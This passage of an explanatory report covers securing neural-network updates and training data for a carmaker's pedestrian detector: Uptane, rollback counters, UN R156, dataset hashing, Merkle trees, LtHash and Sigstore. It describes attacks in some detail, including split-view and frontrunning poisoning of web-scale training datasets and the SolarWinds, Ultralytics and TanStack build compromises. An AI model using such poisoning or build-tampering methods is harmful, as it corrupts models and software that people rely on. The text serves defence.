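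A mismatch in preprocessing could be just as serious. If the old code supplies pixel values from 0 to 255 and the new weights were trained on values from 0 to 1, the inputs will be up to 255 times too large. The carmaker should therefore test and release the weights, code and thresholds as a set, with one manifest that lists all their digests.

Uptane helps when all three run on the camera computer. The director's Targets metadata may list each controller only once, so the natural method is to pack them into a single image with one digest. The camera computer can write that image to spare memory, check it, and switch to it in one step. A power failure halfway through would leave the old set intact.

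The problem returns if the braking threshold is stored on the brake controller. An attacker could let the camera's update through and block the brake controller's, which Uptane calls a partial bundle installation attack. Snapshot metadata doesn't prevent this, because the repositories are working correctly. The two controllers should compare release numbers when the car starts and keep automatic braking off if the numbers differ.

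Uptane also allows delta updates, which contain only the parts of a file that have changed. They would save little for a model retrained from scratch, because nearly every weight changes.

To block the old weights, the carmaker could give release 1.0 a counter of 7 and release 1.1 a counter of 8. Once a car has installed 1.1, it refuses any image whose counter is below 8. The car has to protect its record of the counter, or an attacker who can write to its memory could reset it. For this purpose, the full and medium EVITA modules include counters that can only go up. Uptane recommends release counters but doesn't require them.

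If version 1.1 turns out to be worse than 1.0, the carmaker can go back to 1.0 by signing new metadata that lists the old image with a counter of 9. The car accepts the old image because the counter has gone up, and engineers can still match the image to its original test results because its digest hasn't changed.

### When verification fails

When the camera computer's weights fail the check at startup, an attacker could be responsible, but a worn memory cell is much more likely. If random faults caused one failure in every million starts, a fleet of a million cars that each started three times a day would average three such failures a day.

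Refusing to start would be excessive for a car with a driver, as people drive older cars without automatic braking all the time. It could strand someone at night, and it would let an attacker immobilise the car by changing a single byte. It would make sense for a driverless taxi, which has nobody else on board to watch for pedestrians.

The early hardware designs allowed less severe responses than halting the processor. With SHE, a failed boot check makes selected keys unavailable, but the main processor can keep running. Apvrille and colleagues' requirements allow a controller to block altered software "if so required", and prohibit security services from reducing the availability of processors and networks.

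Another response is to fall back to the previous release, which takes another 25 MB of storage. But if that release is 1.0, the car will again miss pedestrians under umbrellas. An attacker who couldn't install 1.0 directly could get the same result by corrupting 1.1. The carmaker should therefore allow fallback only to releases it hasn't withdrawn. A spare copy of the current release takes the same space and avoids this problem, but it doesn't help if the current release is faulty.

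The car could also run in a degraded mode, with automatic pedestrian braking off and a warning on the dashboard. The driver may overlook the warning, particularly after months of relying on the system, so the carmaker has to test whether drivers notice it.

For a car with a driver, the best order is probably to try the spare copy, then an earlier release that the carmaker still permits, and then the degraded mode. Each is a different configuration, and the safety case needs evidence for all three. At Infineon's rate, checking a spare copy would add another 0.4 seconds, normally while the car is still parked.

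The car should raise its release counter only after a new release has started and passed its self-tests. If it raises the counter as soon as it has copied release 1.1 into memory, and 1.1 then fails to start, rollback protection will prevent the car from restoring 1.0.

### What UN Regulation 156 and ISO 24089 require

*UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), from UNECE, the UN body that coordinates vehicle rules, introduced a legal requirement that vehicles be able to return to the previous software version or enter a safe state after a failed or interrupted over-the-air update. The regulation defines a safe state as an operating mode "without an unreasonable level of risk". It entered into force in January 2021, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024.

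R156 defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of "digital data and instruction", so it covers weights as well as programs. An update can change configuration parameters, which would include the braking threshold. Manufacturers must protect the authenticity and integrity of updates to "reasonably prevent their compromise". They choose the method, and the regulation mentions neither signatures nor secure boot.

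Before issuing release 1.1, the carmaker would have to confirm that the release is compatible with each target car's last known configuration. It would also have to assess whether existing test results still cover the modified vehicle, and record that the update had passed verification and validation. Approval authorities assess the carmaker's update process, issue a certificate valid for up to three years and test a sample vehicle.

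R156 identifies software by the RXSWIN, a number linked to a vehicle's approval under a particular UN regulation. The X stands for the regulation, so the identifier for automatic emergency braking in cars, under Regulation 152, is R152SWIN. An inspector can read these numbers through the car's diagnostic port. If the manufacturer doesn't store them in the car, the inspector must be able to read the software versions through the port instead.

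The RXSWIN has to change only when a modification leads to a new or extended approval, so two releases of the detector could have the same RXSWIN. To find out which weights a car was running, an investigator would also need the manufacturer's register, which lists the software versions for each RXSWIN with their "integrity validation data". That data may be a hash or a checksum, but the carmaker should use a hash because an attacker can alter the weights and still produce the same checksum.

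The approval authority or its testing body must keep the formal approval documents available for at least ten years after production ends. The manufacturer must do the same for any additional material it keeps for inspection. If the last car produced stays on the road for fifteen years, both requirements could expire five years before it goes out of use.

In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, names ISO 24089 as the closest standard to R156. The standard, published in 2023, covers the manufacturer's organisation, its servers, the vehicle, the update package and the campaign that delivers it. It calls for manufacturers to protect packages and track vehicle configurations, but doesn't prescribe particular technologies. A carmaker could use Uptane to meet much of the technical part, but would still have to show who approved release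 1.1 and why it was safe to install.

### Model updates in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, the UN's vehicle forum voted 42 to none to revise R156's rules on software identification, according to *UN R156* by GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs also lists one reading that regulators discussed in 2026, under which updating a registered car would require an RXSWIN for every type approval the manufacturer assesses during the update. Manufacturers could leave out systems they didn't plan to update.

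GlobalAutoRegs summarises a May 2026 proposal that would add software identification to thirteen regulations, including Regulation 152. Manufacturers would have to tell testers which hardware and software influence performance, and a detector's weights clearly do. The proposal would also let manufacturers seek separate approvals for software in new cars and in cars already on the road. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, had called for harmonising national laws so that manufacturers could send software updates to registered cars.

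None of these rules defines a neural network as a separate kind of update. Carmakers publish little about how they package weights, but Tesla, for example, delivers new driving networks inside its general software releases. This keeps weights and code together. However, a release number alone may not show whether the network has changed, so the weights still need their own digest in the records.

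How many cars use Uptane is also unclear. In 2021, its own developers predicted that about a third of new cars on US roads would include it within a few years. Chipmakers are meanwhile preparing for quantum computers that could weaken current signatures. According to RX Electronics' *Strengthening Automotive Cybersecurity for the Software-Defined Vehicle Era* (2026), Infineon's AURIX TC49, released in February 2026, supports post-quantum cryptography, and Infineon intends such chips for uses including secure boot and over-the-air updates.

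Updates will probably become more frequent. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, expects AI tools such as Anthropic's Mythos to increase the number of vulnerabilities manufacturers have to assess and patch. Even a patch to an image-processing library could change the detector's input, so the carmaker would have to test the whole set again. At 50 images a second, running the 50,000 test images would take about 17 minutes. Repeating the road tests would take far longer, and the carmaker would have to decide how many it could skip while the vulnerability remained unpatched.

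## Hashing and versioning datasets that are large and keep changing (from 2015)

The carmaker needs more pictures of people with umbrellas to fix the umbrella problem, so the dataset changes along with the detector. Test cars send in new images every night, annotators correct badly drawn boxes from last year, and pedestrians occasionally ask the company to delete a photograph. One digest over the 2 million images identifies only one state of the dataset. The engineers also have to recover earlier states and show how they differ from the present one, preferably without storing and hashing everything again each night.

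### Content addressing

In a content-addressed store, a file's name is its hash. When an engineer requests a file by its hash, their software hashes the bytes the store returns and checks that the result matches the name. Nobody can put a different file under the same name, and the store keeps only one copy of identical files.

A version of the dataset is then just a list of names. At 500 KB per image, the carmaker's 2 million images take up 1 TB. If release 1.1 drops 100,000 of them and adds 200,000, the engineers write a new list and the store grows by 100 GB. Release 1.0's list still works as long as nobody deletes the dropped images.

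Programmers have long kept source code this way in Git, a version control tool, but Git normally copies a project's whole history to every developer's computer, which is impractical for a terabyte of images. In 2015 GitHub released Git LFS, an extension that stores large files elsewhere and puts small pointer files in the project. GitHub's *About Git Large File Storage* shows a three-line pointer for an 85 MB file, which gives the format version, the file's SHA-256 digest and its size. The Git LFS specification supports no other hash function. However, most Git projects still use SHA-1 to name each commit, the record of one version of the project, including its pointers.

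DVC (Data Version Control), an open-source tool from 2017, also uses pointers, and can record which script turned which input files into which outputs. By default it names files by their MD5 hash. MD5 still detects accidental changes, but cryptographers have been able to produce collisions since 2004, and an ordinary laptop can now do it in seconds. An insider could therefore prepare two images with the same MD5 hash and swap one for the other without changing the hash. The carmaker can keep using either tool for storage, as long as it also signs a manifest of SHA-256 digests.

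### Splitting files into chunks

Git LFS stores a complete new copy of any file that changes. If the annotators keep all their boxes in one 1 GB file and correct a few every working day, storage grows by about 250 GB a year, nearly all of it duplicate data.

Hugging Face, which hosts public models and datasets, had this problem on a much larger scale. Its *From Files to Chunks* (2024) reports over 30 petabytes (30,000 TB) in Git LFS storage. The company has since moved to Xet, which splits files into chunks of about 64 KB and stores each under its own hash.

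Xet sets chunk boundaries based on the file's contents rather than every 64 KB. With fixed 64 KB chunks, the 1 GB label file would have about 15,000 chunks. If an annotator added a 60-byte box near the beginning, all the later bytes would shift by 60 places, and almost every chunk would change.

1. The software slides a small window along the file and computes a quick, non-cryptographic hash of the bytes inside it.
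2. It ends a chunk wherever that hash meets a fixed condition. If the condition is that the last 16 bits are all zero, this happens about once in every 65,536 positions.
3. It computes a cryptographic hash of each chunk and uploads only the chunks that the store lacks.

Once the window has passed the new box, it contains the same bytes as before, so the software finds the old boundaries again, 60 places further on. Usually only one chunk changes. According to Hugging Face's *Deduplication*, Xet then groups new chunks into 64 MB blocks for upload.

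Hugging Face tested the method on CORD-19, a collection of COVID-19 research papers with 50 updates. Storage fell from 8.9 GB under Git LFS to 3.52 GB, and the average upload time fell from 47 minutes to 24. Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025) reports that the company had moved 500,000 projects holding 20 petabytes by July 2025. A draft internet specification, IETF's *XET* (2025), would let others build compatible software.

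The carmaker would save much less on its images, because they rarely change once added and storing them as whole files already avoids duplicates. Compression can also undermine the method, because a small edit may alter most of the compressed bytes after it. Hugging Face's *Parquet Content-Defined Chunking* (2025) describes a fix for Parquet, a common format for large tables. The software that writes the file places the file's internal divisions at content-defined boundaries.

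Chunk hashes are poor identifiers for a release because another version of the software might split the same file differently. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, a Xet pointer also contains the SHA-256 digest of the whole file, which is the better value to put in a signed manifest.

### Merkle trees

A manifest of 2 million SHA-256 digests takes 64 MB plus the file names, and a computer can rehash it in well under a second, so the detector's dataset needs nothing more elaborate. But a carmaker that kept frames from its whole fleet might have a billion records. The manifest would grow to 32 GB, and an auditor checking that one frame belonged to the dataset would need all of it.

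A Merkle tree avoids this.

1. The carmaker hashes each record, which gives a billion digests.
2. It joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 500 million.
3. It repeats the second step until one digest, the root, remains, and signs the root.

This takes about 30 rounds, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. To show that a frame is in the dataset, the carmaker gives the auditor the digest that was paired with it at each level:

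30 levels × 32 bytes = 960 bytes.

The auditor hashes the frame, joins the result to the first of these digests, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining digest. If the last result equals the signed root, the frame is in the dataset. A forger would have to find a hash collision somewhere along the path.

When an annotator corrects one record, the carmaker recomputes that record's digest and the 30 nodes above it. The tree can also be used to find an altered record when two offices have different roots. They compare the two digests below the root, follow the one that differs, and repeat until they reach the record in 30 steps.

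Joining more than two digests at a time makes the tree shallower but the proofs longer. An Ethereum Improvement Proposal, a design document for the Ethereum blockchain, gives the example of a tree with 12 levels and 16 branches at each node. A proof in that tree needs 15 neighbouring digests at each level, which total 5,760 bytes.

The tree for a billion records contains about 2 billion digests, or 64 GB. New records have to go at the end, because inserting one in the middle would change all the later pairs. The software must also hash records and pairs differently, usually by putting a different byte in front of each before hashing. Otherwise someone could take two digests from inside the tree and present them as a 64-byte record that the carmaker had approved.

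### Lattice hashing

Lattice hashing does without the tree. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes one version, LtHash, which the company uses to check updates to a configuration database as they pass from server to server. LtHash turns each record r into 1,024 numbers between 0 and 65,535, which take up 2 KB. The digest of the dataset D is the sum of these lists, position by position, with anything above 65,535 wrapping round to zero:

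LtHash(D) = h(r₁) + h(r₂) + … + h(rₙ) mod 2¹⁶.

If the first number in the total is 65,000 and a new record contributes 1,000, the sum of 66,000 wraps round to 464. Subtracting 1,000 later brings back 65,000. To correct a label, the carmaker subtracts the hash of the old record and adds the hash of the new one:

LtHash(D*) = LtHash(D) − h(old) + h(new).

This takes the same time for a thousand records as for a billion and doesn't require keeping a tree in memory. The blockchain Solana adopted the method for similar reasons. Its *SIMD-0215* is meant to make it practical to hash the state of billions of accounts.

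Addition gives the same total in any order, so each record has to include its own identifier. If the carmaker hashed images and boxes as separate records without identifiers, an insider could swap the boxes of two images without changing the digest.

LtHash has no equivalent of the 960-byte proof. If the carmaker gave an auditor the total without a certain frame, the auditor could add the frame's hash and get the signed digest. This wouldn't prove that the frame was in the dataset, because anyone can calculate a total that works for any frame, including one that was never there. A mismatch also doesn't show which record is wrong. LtHash suits a team that wants to check a complete copy, but outside auditors who check individual records need a tree.

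### Sentry

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, uses both methods. They argue that users should check a model or dataset every time they load it, because insiders can tamper with stored files. Checking on the main processor is slow, taking up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Some computers also load data straight into graphics processor (GPU) memory, bypassing the main processor. Sentry therefore hashes the data on the GPU.

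To hash a model, Sentry has each GPU thread hash a block of 8,192 bytes, and the GPU combines the results in a Merkle tree. The model's layers are scattered in memory, and copying GPT2-XL into one continuous block would take another 8.6 GB. The best version instead reads the layers where they are and needs only 54 MB of extra memory. Sentry can also give each layer its own digest, so users can see which layers someone changed in later training. Gan and Ghodsi got identical digests on four types of GPU. Hashing uses whole-number arithmetic, which avoids the rounding differences that make retraining hard to repeat.

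Sentry hashes datasets with a lattice hash because training programs shuffle the images, and the hash's total doesn't depend on their order. It keeps a running total for each organisation that supplied data and, at the end, compares the totals with the signed digests. Authentication took 15% longer with 128 suppliers than with one.

The GPU's largest speed-ups over the main processor were 269 times for models (GPT2-XL with SHA-3) and 180 times for datasets (the authentication step alone). With SHA-256, for which many processors have special instructions, the same GPU was between 1.1 and 30 times faster. Loading, checking and preparing the data together ran up to 27 times faster for images and 10 times faster for text. The baseline hashed each file from beginning to end, so it probably used only one of the processor's 64 cores. A tree hash spread across all of them would have narrowed the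 gap. An ordinary processor can hash the pedestrian detector's 100 MB file in a fraction of a second, so the GPU would help the carmaker mainly with the dataset.

Sentry's running total is complete only after every image has passed through once. By then the detector has learned from unverified images, and if the check fails, the carmaker has to discard the run. The image digests cover decoded pixel values, and different programs can decode the same JPEG file slightly differently, so the carmaker would have to use the same decoder version every time. It would also have to add the boxes to each record, because Sentry stores the label beside the digest.

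The short length of Sentry's lattice digest is a more serious concern. It has 64 bytes, or 32 numbers, while Facebook's has 2 KB, or 1,024 numbers. An attacker could make many slightly different versions of each of a million images and search for a combination that adds up to the approved total. In 2002, the cryptographer David Wagner published a method that builds such combinations a few bits at a time. Against a 64-byte digest, it would need very roughly 2⁴⁵ steps, which a rented GPU cluster could perform. If the check relies only on the final total, the carmaker should use the 2 KB version.

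Gan and Ghodsi's threat model covers tampering at any point before the data reaches GPU memory. It assumes that the computers that sign and verify are secure and that certificates are reliable. They suggest that GPUs with protected memory could relax the assumption that the user's computer is secure. When signing, Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory, whereas a carmaker would normally keep such a key inside a hardware security module (HSM).

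### Datasets published as lists of links

The publishers of many large image datasets release a list of web addresses, with a caption for each, instead of the images themselves, because storing the images would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the publisher examined them.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit the delay between a publisher listing an image's address and a user downloading the image. Web domains expire when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys one can serve any picture from the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the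 user see different data at the same address.

The researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests that arrived. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned, though they sent no images in response. To measure the effect of poisoning, they trained a model on their own copy of LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. The model misclassified a chosen image as the attacker intended 60% of the time. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

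The remedy is to publish a SHA-256 digest of each image beside its address. The user's software hashes each image it downloads and discards any that don't match. Two older datasets of faces already included digests, but most of the popular download scripts didn't check them. After the researchers contacted the publishers, six datasets added SHA-256 digests, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download tool. Publishers have to compute the digests from the original images, because digests computed from a later download would also match any images that had changed by then.

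Websites also change images for harmless reasons, such as shrinking them to save space, and each change produces a new digest. Carlini and colleagues compared the Conceptual Captions 3M images downloaded in 2018 with those served from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, though nearly all of them were presumably harmless. The images that passed might also be a skewed sample, since they come from sites that don't alter their files.

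A check based on perceptual hashes, which are similar for similar pictures, would accept a resized image. But an attacker can alter a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues reject them as a defence. If the carmaker wants umbrella pictures from the web, it should store its own copies where the law allows, and hash those.

### Snapshots and logs

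Publishers of data that keeps changing often release snapshots, which are complete copies made at a stated time. Wikipedia releases them twice a month, and developers train many language models on them. Hashing a snapshot protects it from later changes, including corrections. If a vandal edits an article just before the snapshot and an editor reverses the change ten minutes later, the snapshot keeps the vandalised text.

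Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. Wikipedia's software copies articles in a fixed order, and the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, though limits on editing would probably prevent anything on that scale. They propose holding each snapshot back and applying corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. The carmaker can likewise hold new images for review before adding them to a baseline.

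An append-only log can record every change between snapshots. The team corrects a mistake by adding a new entry, never by editing an old one. One image's history might look like this.

| Entry | Action | What the entry contains | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000,001 | Add | Digests of the image and its boxes | Collection server |
| 2,000,417 | Correct | Old and new digests of the boxes, and the reason: a child had no box | Annotator |
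| 2,001,230 | Delete | Digest of the image and the number of the legal request | Privacy office |

If the log is a Merkle tree, an auditor who kept last year's root can use a few dozen digests to check that this year's log only adds to the old one. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs for web datasets, so that a dishonest publisher would risk discovery by giving different lists to different users. A log entry doesn't show that the correction it records was right.

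Correcting the test labels can raise a detector's miss rate even when its weights haven't changed. This happens, for example, if annotators add 100 missing boxes to the test set and the detector misses 60 of those pedestrians. The carmaker should record the digest of the test labels with every score, and run the old detector on the new labels before comparing two releases.

### What the NSA and C2PA recommend

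In May 2025, the NSA and other US agencies released joint guidance on securing AI data with partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK (NSA, 2025; full text in Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). The agencies recommend a signed database with an append-only record of changes. Whoever first supplies the data signs it, and whoever revises it signs the revision, preferably with quantum-resistant signatures. The agencies also recommend that the training software verify the database's certificate at the start of each run, and that the team abort the training and audit the whole database if the check fails.

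The agencies also want a new entry for every lasting change to an item, such as cropping or resizing. The guidance exempts the temporary flips and crops that training programs often make and then discard. Without this exemption, the carmaker would have to store many copies of each image. For datasets of links, the agencies adopt Carlini and colleagues' digests and ask publishers to download their own lists periodically to check for changes.

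The guidance is less careful when it recommends "checksums and cryptographic hashes" for detecting tampering, since only the hashes work against an attacker. The agencies also suggest that buyers demand certification that a dataset contains no known compromised data. The reliability of that certification depends on how thoroughly the data was searched, and the agencies concede that filtering web-scale data is still done on a best-effort basis.

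C2PA, an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching signed records of origin, called Content Credentials, to photographs and videos. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends Content Credentials to datasets. A dataset in one file gets one credential, while a dataset in many files has a top-level manifest that lists each file's address and digest. Most dataset formats don't support embedding a credential, so the publisher keeps it in a separate file.

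C2PA also recommends separate lists for the training, test and evaluation images. An attacker can poison a model by changing the annotations, the split between these groups or the order in which the model sees the images, and a digest of the images alone would miss these changes. But C2PA goes too far in suggesting that statistical analysis of the groups can prove that nobody cherry-picked them. A team could try fifty splits, publish the one with the best results and sign it correctly. One of the sample manifests also specifies SHA-1, which the carmaker shouldn't copy.

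Neither document specifies a format that every tool can read. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) describes work at Google and the Open Source Security Foundation to list models, datasets and related files in a single signed manifest. With enough of these manifests, a company that learned of a poisoned dataset could look up every model whose manifest lists it.

### Deleting images from a baseline

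Suppose a pedestrian recognises herself in a published sample of the carmaker's images and asks the company to erase her picture. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people this right in many circumstances, and a recognisable face is personal data. But the picture belongs to the baseline for release 1.0, which the carmaker promised to preserve. The regulation has exceptions, including for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The carmaker's lawyers would have to decide whether one training image qualifies, and the answer may differ for an image that matters to an accident investigation.

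The joint guidance recommends append-only storage "where feasible" and accepts that a team may need to delete old material, but it doesn't explain how to reconcile the two. This is harder in a content-addressed store, because ten releases may share a single copy of an image, and deleting that copy removes the image from all ten.

The carmaker can delete the image and keep its digest. The old manifest, root and signature remain valid because none of them requires the image, and the carmaker can still verify the other 1,999,999 images. To make backup copies unreadable too, the carmaker can encrypt each image with a separate key and destroy that key when it has to delete the image. With LtHash, the engineers have to subtract the record's hash while they can still compute it.

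Anyone who has a copy of a deleted picture can hash it and use the leftover digest to confirm that the picture was in the dataset. Nobody can reconstruct the picture from the digest. Switching to LtHash doesn't solve this, because subtracting the new total from the old one gives the hash of the deleted record. The carmaker can prevent such confirmation by hashing each image together with a long random number and deleting the number along with the image. Identical images would then have different names, so the store would no longer merge them.

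Deletion doesn't remove what the detector learned from the picture. The carmaker could no longer repeat the original training exactly, but this matters little because retraining would probably give different weights anyway. Losing test images is worse. If the test set has 200 pedestrians with umbrellas and 20 of them ask for deletion, release 1.2 will be tested on only 180, and the carmaker will have to recalculate release 1.1's score from its stored results for those 180. Blurring faces and number plates before approving a baseline can make such requests rarer, but the carmaker would then have to test the detector on unblurred pedestrians, because those are the ones the car will encounter on the road.

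## Signed records of how software was built (from 2019)

The manifests identify the carmaker's images, but training the detector also requires software that other people wrote, including a training framework, a graphics driver and perhaps hundreds of smaller packages from the internet. Some of the same code ends up in the car. The carmaker receives much of this software already compiled, and for years the usual precaution was to check the publisher's signature. In December 2020, thousands of organisations learned that they had installed a backdoor with a valid signature.

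### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a US company, sold a program called Orion that businesses and government agencies used to monitor their networks. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims With SUNBURST Backdoor* (2020) revealed that attackers had hidden a backdoor in Orion's updates. SolarWinds had signed the file that contained the backdoor on 24 March 2020, almost nine months before the report. After installation, the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then began taking commands from the attackers' servers.

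The attackers had broken into the computers that compiled Orion, so they didn't need to steal the signing key. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the program they left there.

1. Every second, it looked for a running copy of Microsoft's build tool and checked whether the tool was compiling Orion.
2. It compared the MD5 hash of one source file with a stored value, to avoid breaking the build if SolarWinds' engineers had changed the file.
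3. It replaced the file with a backdoored version before the compiler read it.
4. When the compiler had finished, it put the original file back.

Anyone who reviewed the source code before or after the build would have found nothing wrong. The attackers had also rehearsed by getting test code into an update that SolarWinds sent customers in October 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The signature on the later updates correctly showed that SolarWinds had issued them, but customers could not check that they were built from SolarWinds' source code.

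### in-toto

In 2019 Santiago Torres-Arias and colleagues had already published a system for making that check, in-toto, which records each step between the source code and the finished program. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that the project's owner signs a layout, a document that lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and the files that each step may take from the one before. A layout for the carmaker's detection program might contain these rules.

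| Step | Who signs | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Release engineer | Outputs are the approved source files |
| Compile | Build server | Inputs must match the approved source files |
| Test | Test server | Input must match the compiled program |
| Package | Packaging server | Input must match the compiled program; may add only a licence file |

Running each step produces a link, which is a signed list of the hashes of the step's inputs and outputs. The recipient checks the signatures on the layout and every link, then follows the hashes back from the package to the source.

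A rule that the release archive must match the approved source would have exposed the backdoor in xz, a compression tool, which came to light in 2024. A trusted maintainer had hidden most of the malicious code in the public source, disguised as test files, but the altered build script that activated it was only in the release archive.

The SolarWinds attack is harder to catch because in-toto's standard tool hashes the inputs before a step starts and the outputs after it ends, and the attackers swapped the file in between. The build server would have signed a link listing the clean source and the backdoored program, and the link would have passed every rule in the table. The remedy is a layout that requires two independent servers to compile the same source and get the same output. SLSA warns that servers running the same vulnerable pipeline software aren't truly independent, since one attack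 could compromise both. The method also needs builds that repeat exactly, which is feasible for most programs but not for training a detector.

According to Nesbitt, the original in-toto paper examined thirty real attacks and found that the system would have caught almost all of them. That result presumably depends on each project having written a good layout and kept its keys safe.

In-toto's attestation format is its most widely adopted part. Besides its subject and predicate, each statement has a predicate type, a web address that identifies the kind of claim, such as a build record or a test result. A verification tool reads the type to determine which fields to expect, so the same signing and storage software can handle many kinds of statement. Package registries, which programmers download code from, mostly adopted this format without the layouts, so each user has to decide what a proper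 build should look like.

### One signing event in Sigstore

Both schemes rely on developers to look after their keys, and many don't. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, dropped its old signature system in 2023 because hardly anyone could verify the signatures. Sigstore, which Torres-Arias helped create, lets developers sign without a long-lived key. Model publishers later built a signature format for weights on Sigstore.

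Suppose the carmaker uses a small open-source library that resizes camera images. Its maintainers build releases on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs (called workflows). When they release version 2.3, the following happens.

1. GitHub gives the release job a login token. This is a signed statement, valid for a few minutes, that identifies the project, the workflow file and the branch or version tag.
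2. The signing program creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the workflow's identity. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the attestation for version 2.3.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, and discards the private key.
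6. Months later, the carmaker's software checks the package's digest, the signature and the certificate. It uses the log entry or a separate signed timestamp to confirm that the signing took place within the ten minutes.
7. It compares the identity in the certificate with the one it expects: this project, this workflow file and a version tag.

The last check is easy to leave out. Anyone with a GitHub account can get a genuine Fulcio certificate for their own project, so a tool that accepts any valid signature would accept an attacker's signature too. The carmaker has to learn the right identity from a source it trusts, such as the library's documentation, and keep it in its own records.

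The ten-minute limit also failed for a time. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published in December 2026 by a security company, describes a flaw that let an attacker with one stolen token go on signing indefinitely. It involved Ed25519, a common signature method in which a public key A is a point on a curve. A signature consists of a point R and a number S, and the verifier checks that

S·B = R + k·A,

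where B is a fixed point and k is a hash that depends on the message. One point on the curve behaves like zero, and Sigstore accepted it as a public key. With A equal to zero, the term k·A vanishes and the message no longer affects the result. Setting S and R to zero as well gives a single signature that is valid for every file.

The signed timestamp covers the signature but not the file, so an attacker could obtain one timestamp during the ten minutes and attach it, with the same signature, to malicious files years later. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes that day, but unpatched verifiers may still be vulnerable.

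### Monitoring the log

Rekor keeps its entries in a Merkle tree, so auditors can detect a removed or altered entry. A registry also can't secretly replace a published version, because the original digest is in a log the registry doesn't control.

The log helps prevent attacks only if people or programs watch new entries, because it can't stop anyone from making a bad signature. The library's maintainers could set an alert for any signature made in their project's name, and investigate one that appeared while they were all asleep. The carmaker could look for a package that an unfamiliar identity has just signed. If nobody watches, evidence of an attack may sit in public for months and help investigators only after someone has noticed the damage another way. If nobody compares roots, a dishonest log operator could also show different histories to different users.

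Each entry in a public log can reveal the names of the carmaker's own software projects and when they were released. A company can avoid this by running a private copy of Sigstore, but then it has to find its own auditors.

### SLSA levels

An attestation is only as reliable as the system that made it, so SLSA grades those systems. Version 1.2 of the framework has two tracks, one for building software and one for managing its source code. Developers have since tried to apply the build levels to training runs.

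| Level | Requirement | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
| Build 2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| Build 3 | The service isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets out of their reach | Tampering during the build |
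| Source 1 | A version control system stores the code | Confusion about which version is which |
| Source 2 | The system preserves the full history and issues a signed record of each change | Rewriting the history |
| Source 3 | The system continuously enforces the organisation's rules on protected branches | Bypassing required checks |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people review every change | A malicious insider or a stolen account |

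Build 2 would help against an attack like the one on Codecov, a code-testing company, in which someone used leaked credentials to upload an altered file, because the file would have had no record from the build service. Source 4 addresses the case of a contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, who acted alone in changing the code to redirect funds. For SolarWinds, SLSA claims only that the higher build levels would have made the attack more difficult. That seems right, because even Build 3 relies on the build service being sound.

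SLSA levels don't measure code quality, and a dishonest company can build malware at Build 3. A package whose name is one letter away from a popular one's can also have flawless records. The build level covers a single build, not the packages that went into it. If the carmaker's detection program reached Build 3, the image library inside it might still have no record. SLSA leaves those packages out because nobody could start if every component had to reach a level first.

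### Ultralytics

An attack in December 2024 on a PyPI package from Ultralytics tested these records. The package provides YOLO, a popular family of object detectors that a team building a pedestrian detector might well use. PyPI had made attestations generally available only the month before. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that projects got them by default if they used the standard upload tool with trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts uploads from a named workflow rather than from anyone with a password or long-lived token.

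The attackers poisoned the project's build cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time. The genuine release workflow then built a malicious package from the genuine source and uploaded it with an attestation in which every statement was true. A later batch of malicious releases, uploaded with an old token that nobody had revoked, had no attestations.

*Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how this difference helped investigators separate the two batches. The log entries showed that the first releases had come from the real workflow, which led investigators to the cache. Without those entries, they might have spent days looking for a stolen password.

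The records were much less useful to users. A user who required a valid attestation from the right workflow would have installed the first batch and rejected the second. GitHub now describes a package suddenly stopping its use of trusted publishing as a warning sign, and the second batch would have shown that sign.

### Valid attestations on malicious releases in 2026

On 11 May 2026, attackers used a similar method against TanStack, a set of libraries for building websites. In six minutes, they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). SLSA (2026) reconstructs the attack.

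1. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code. An automated check ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache that the release workflow would read later.
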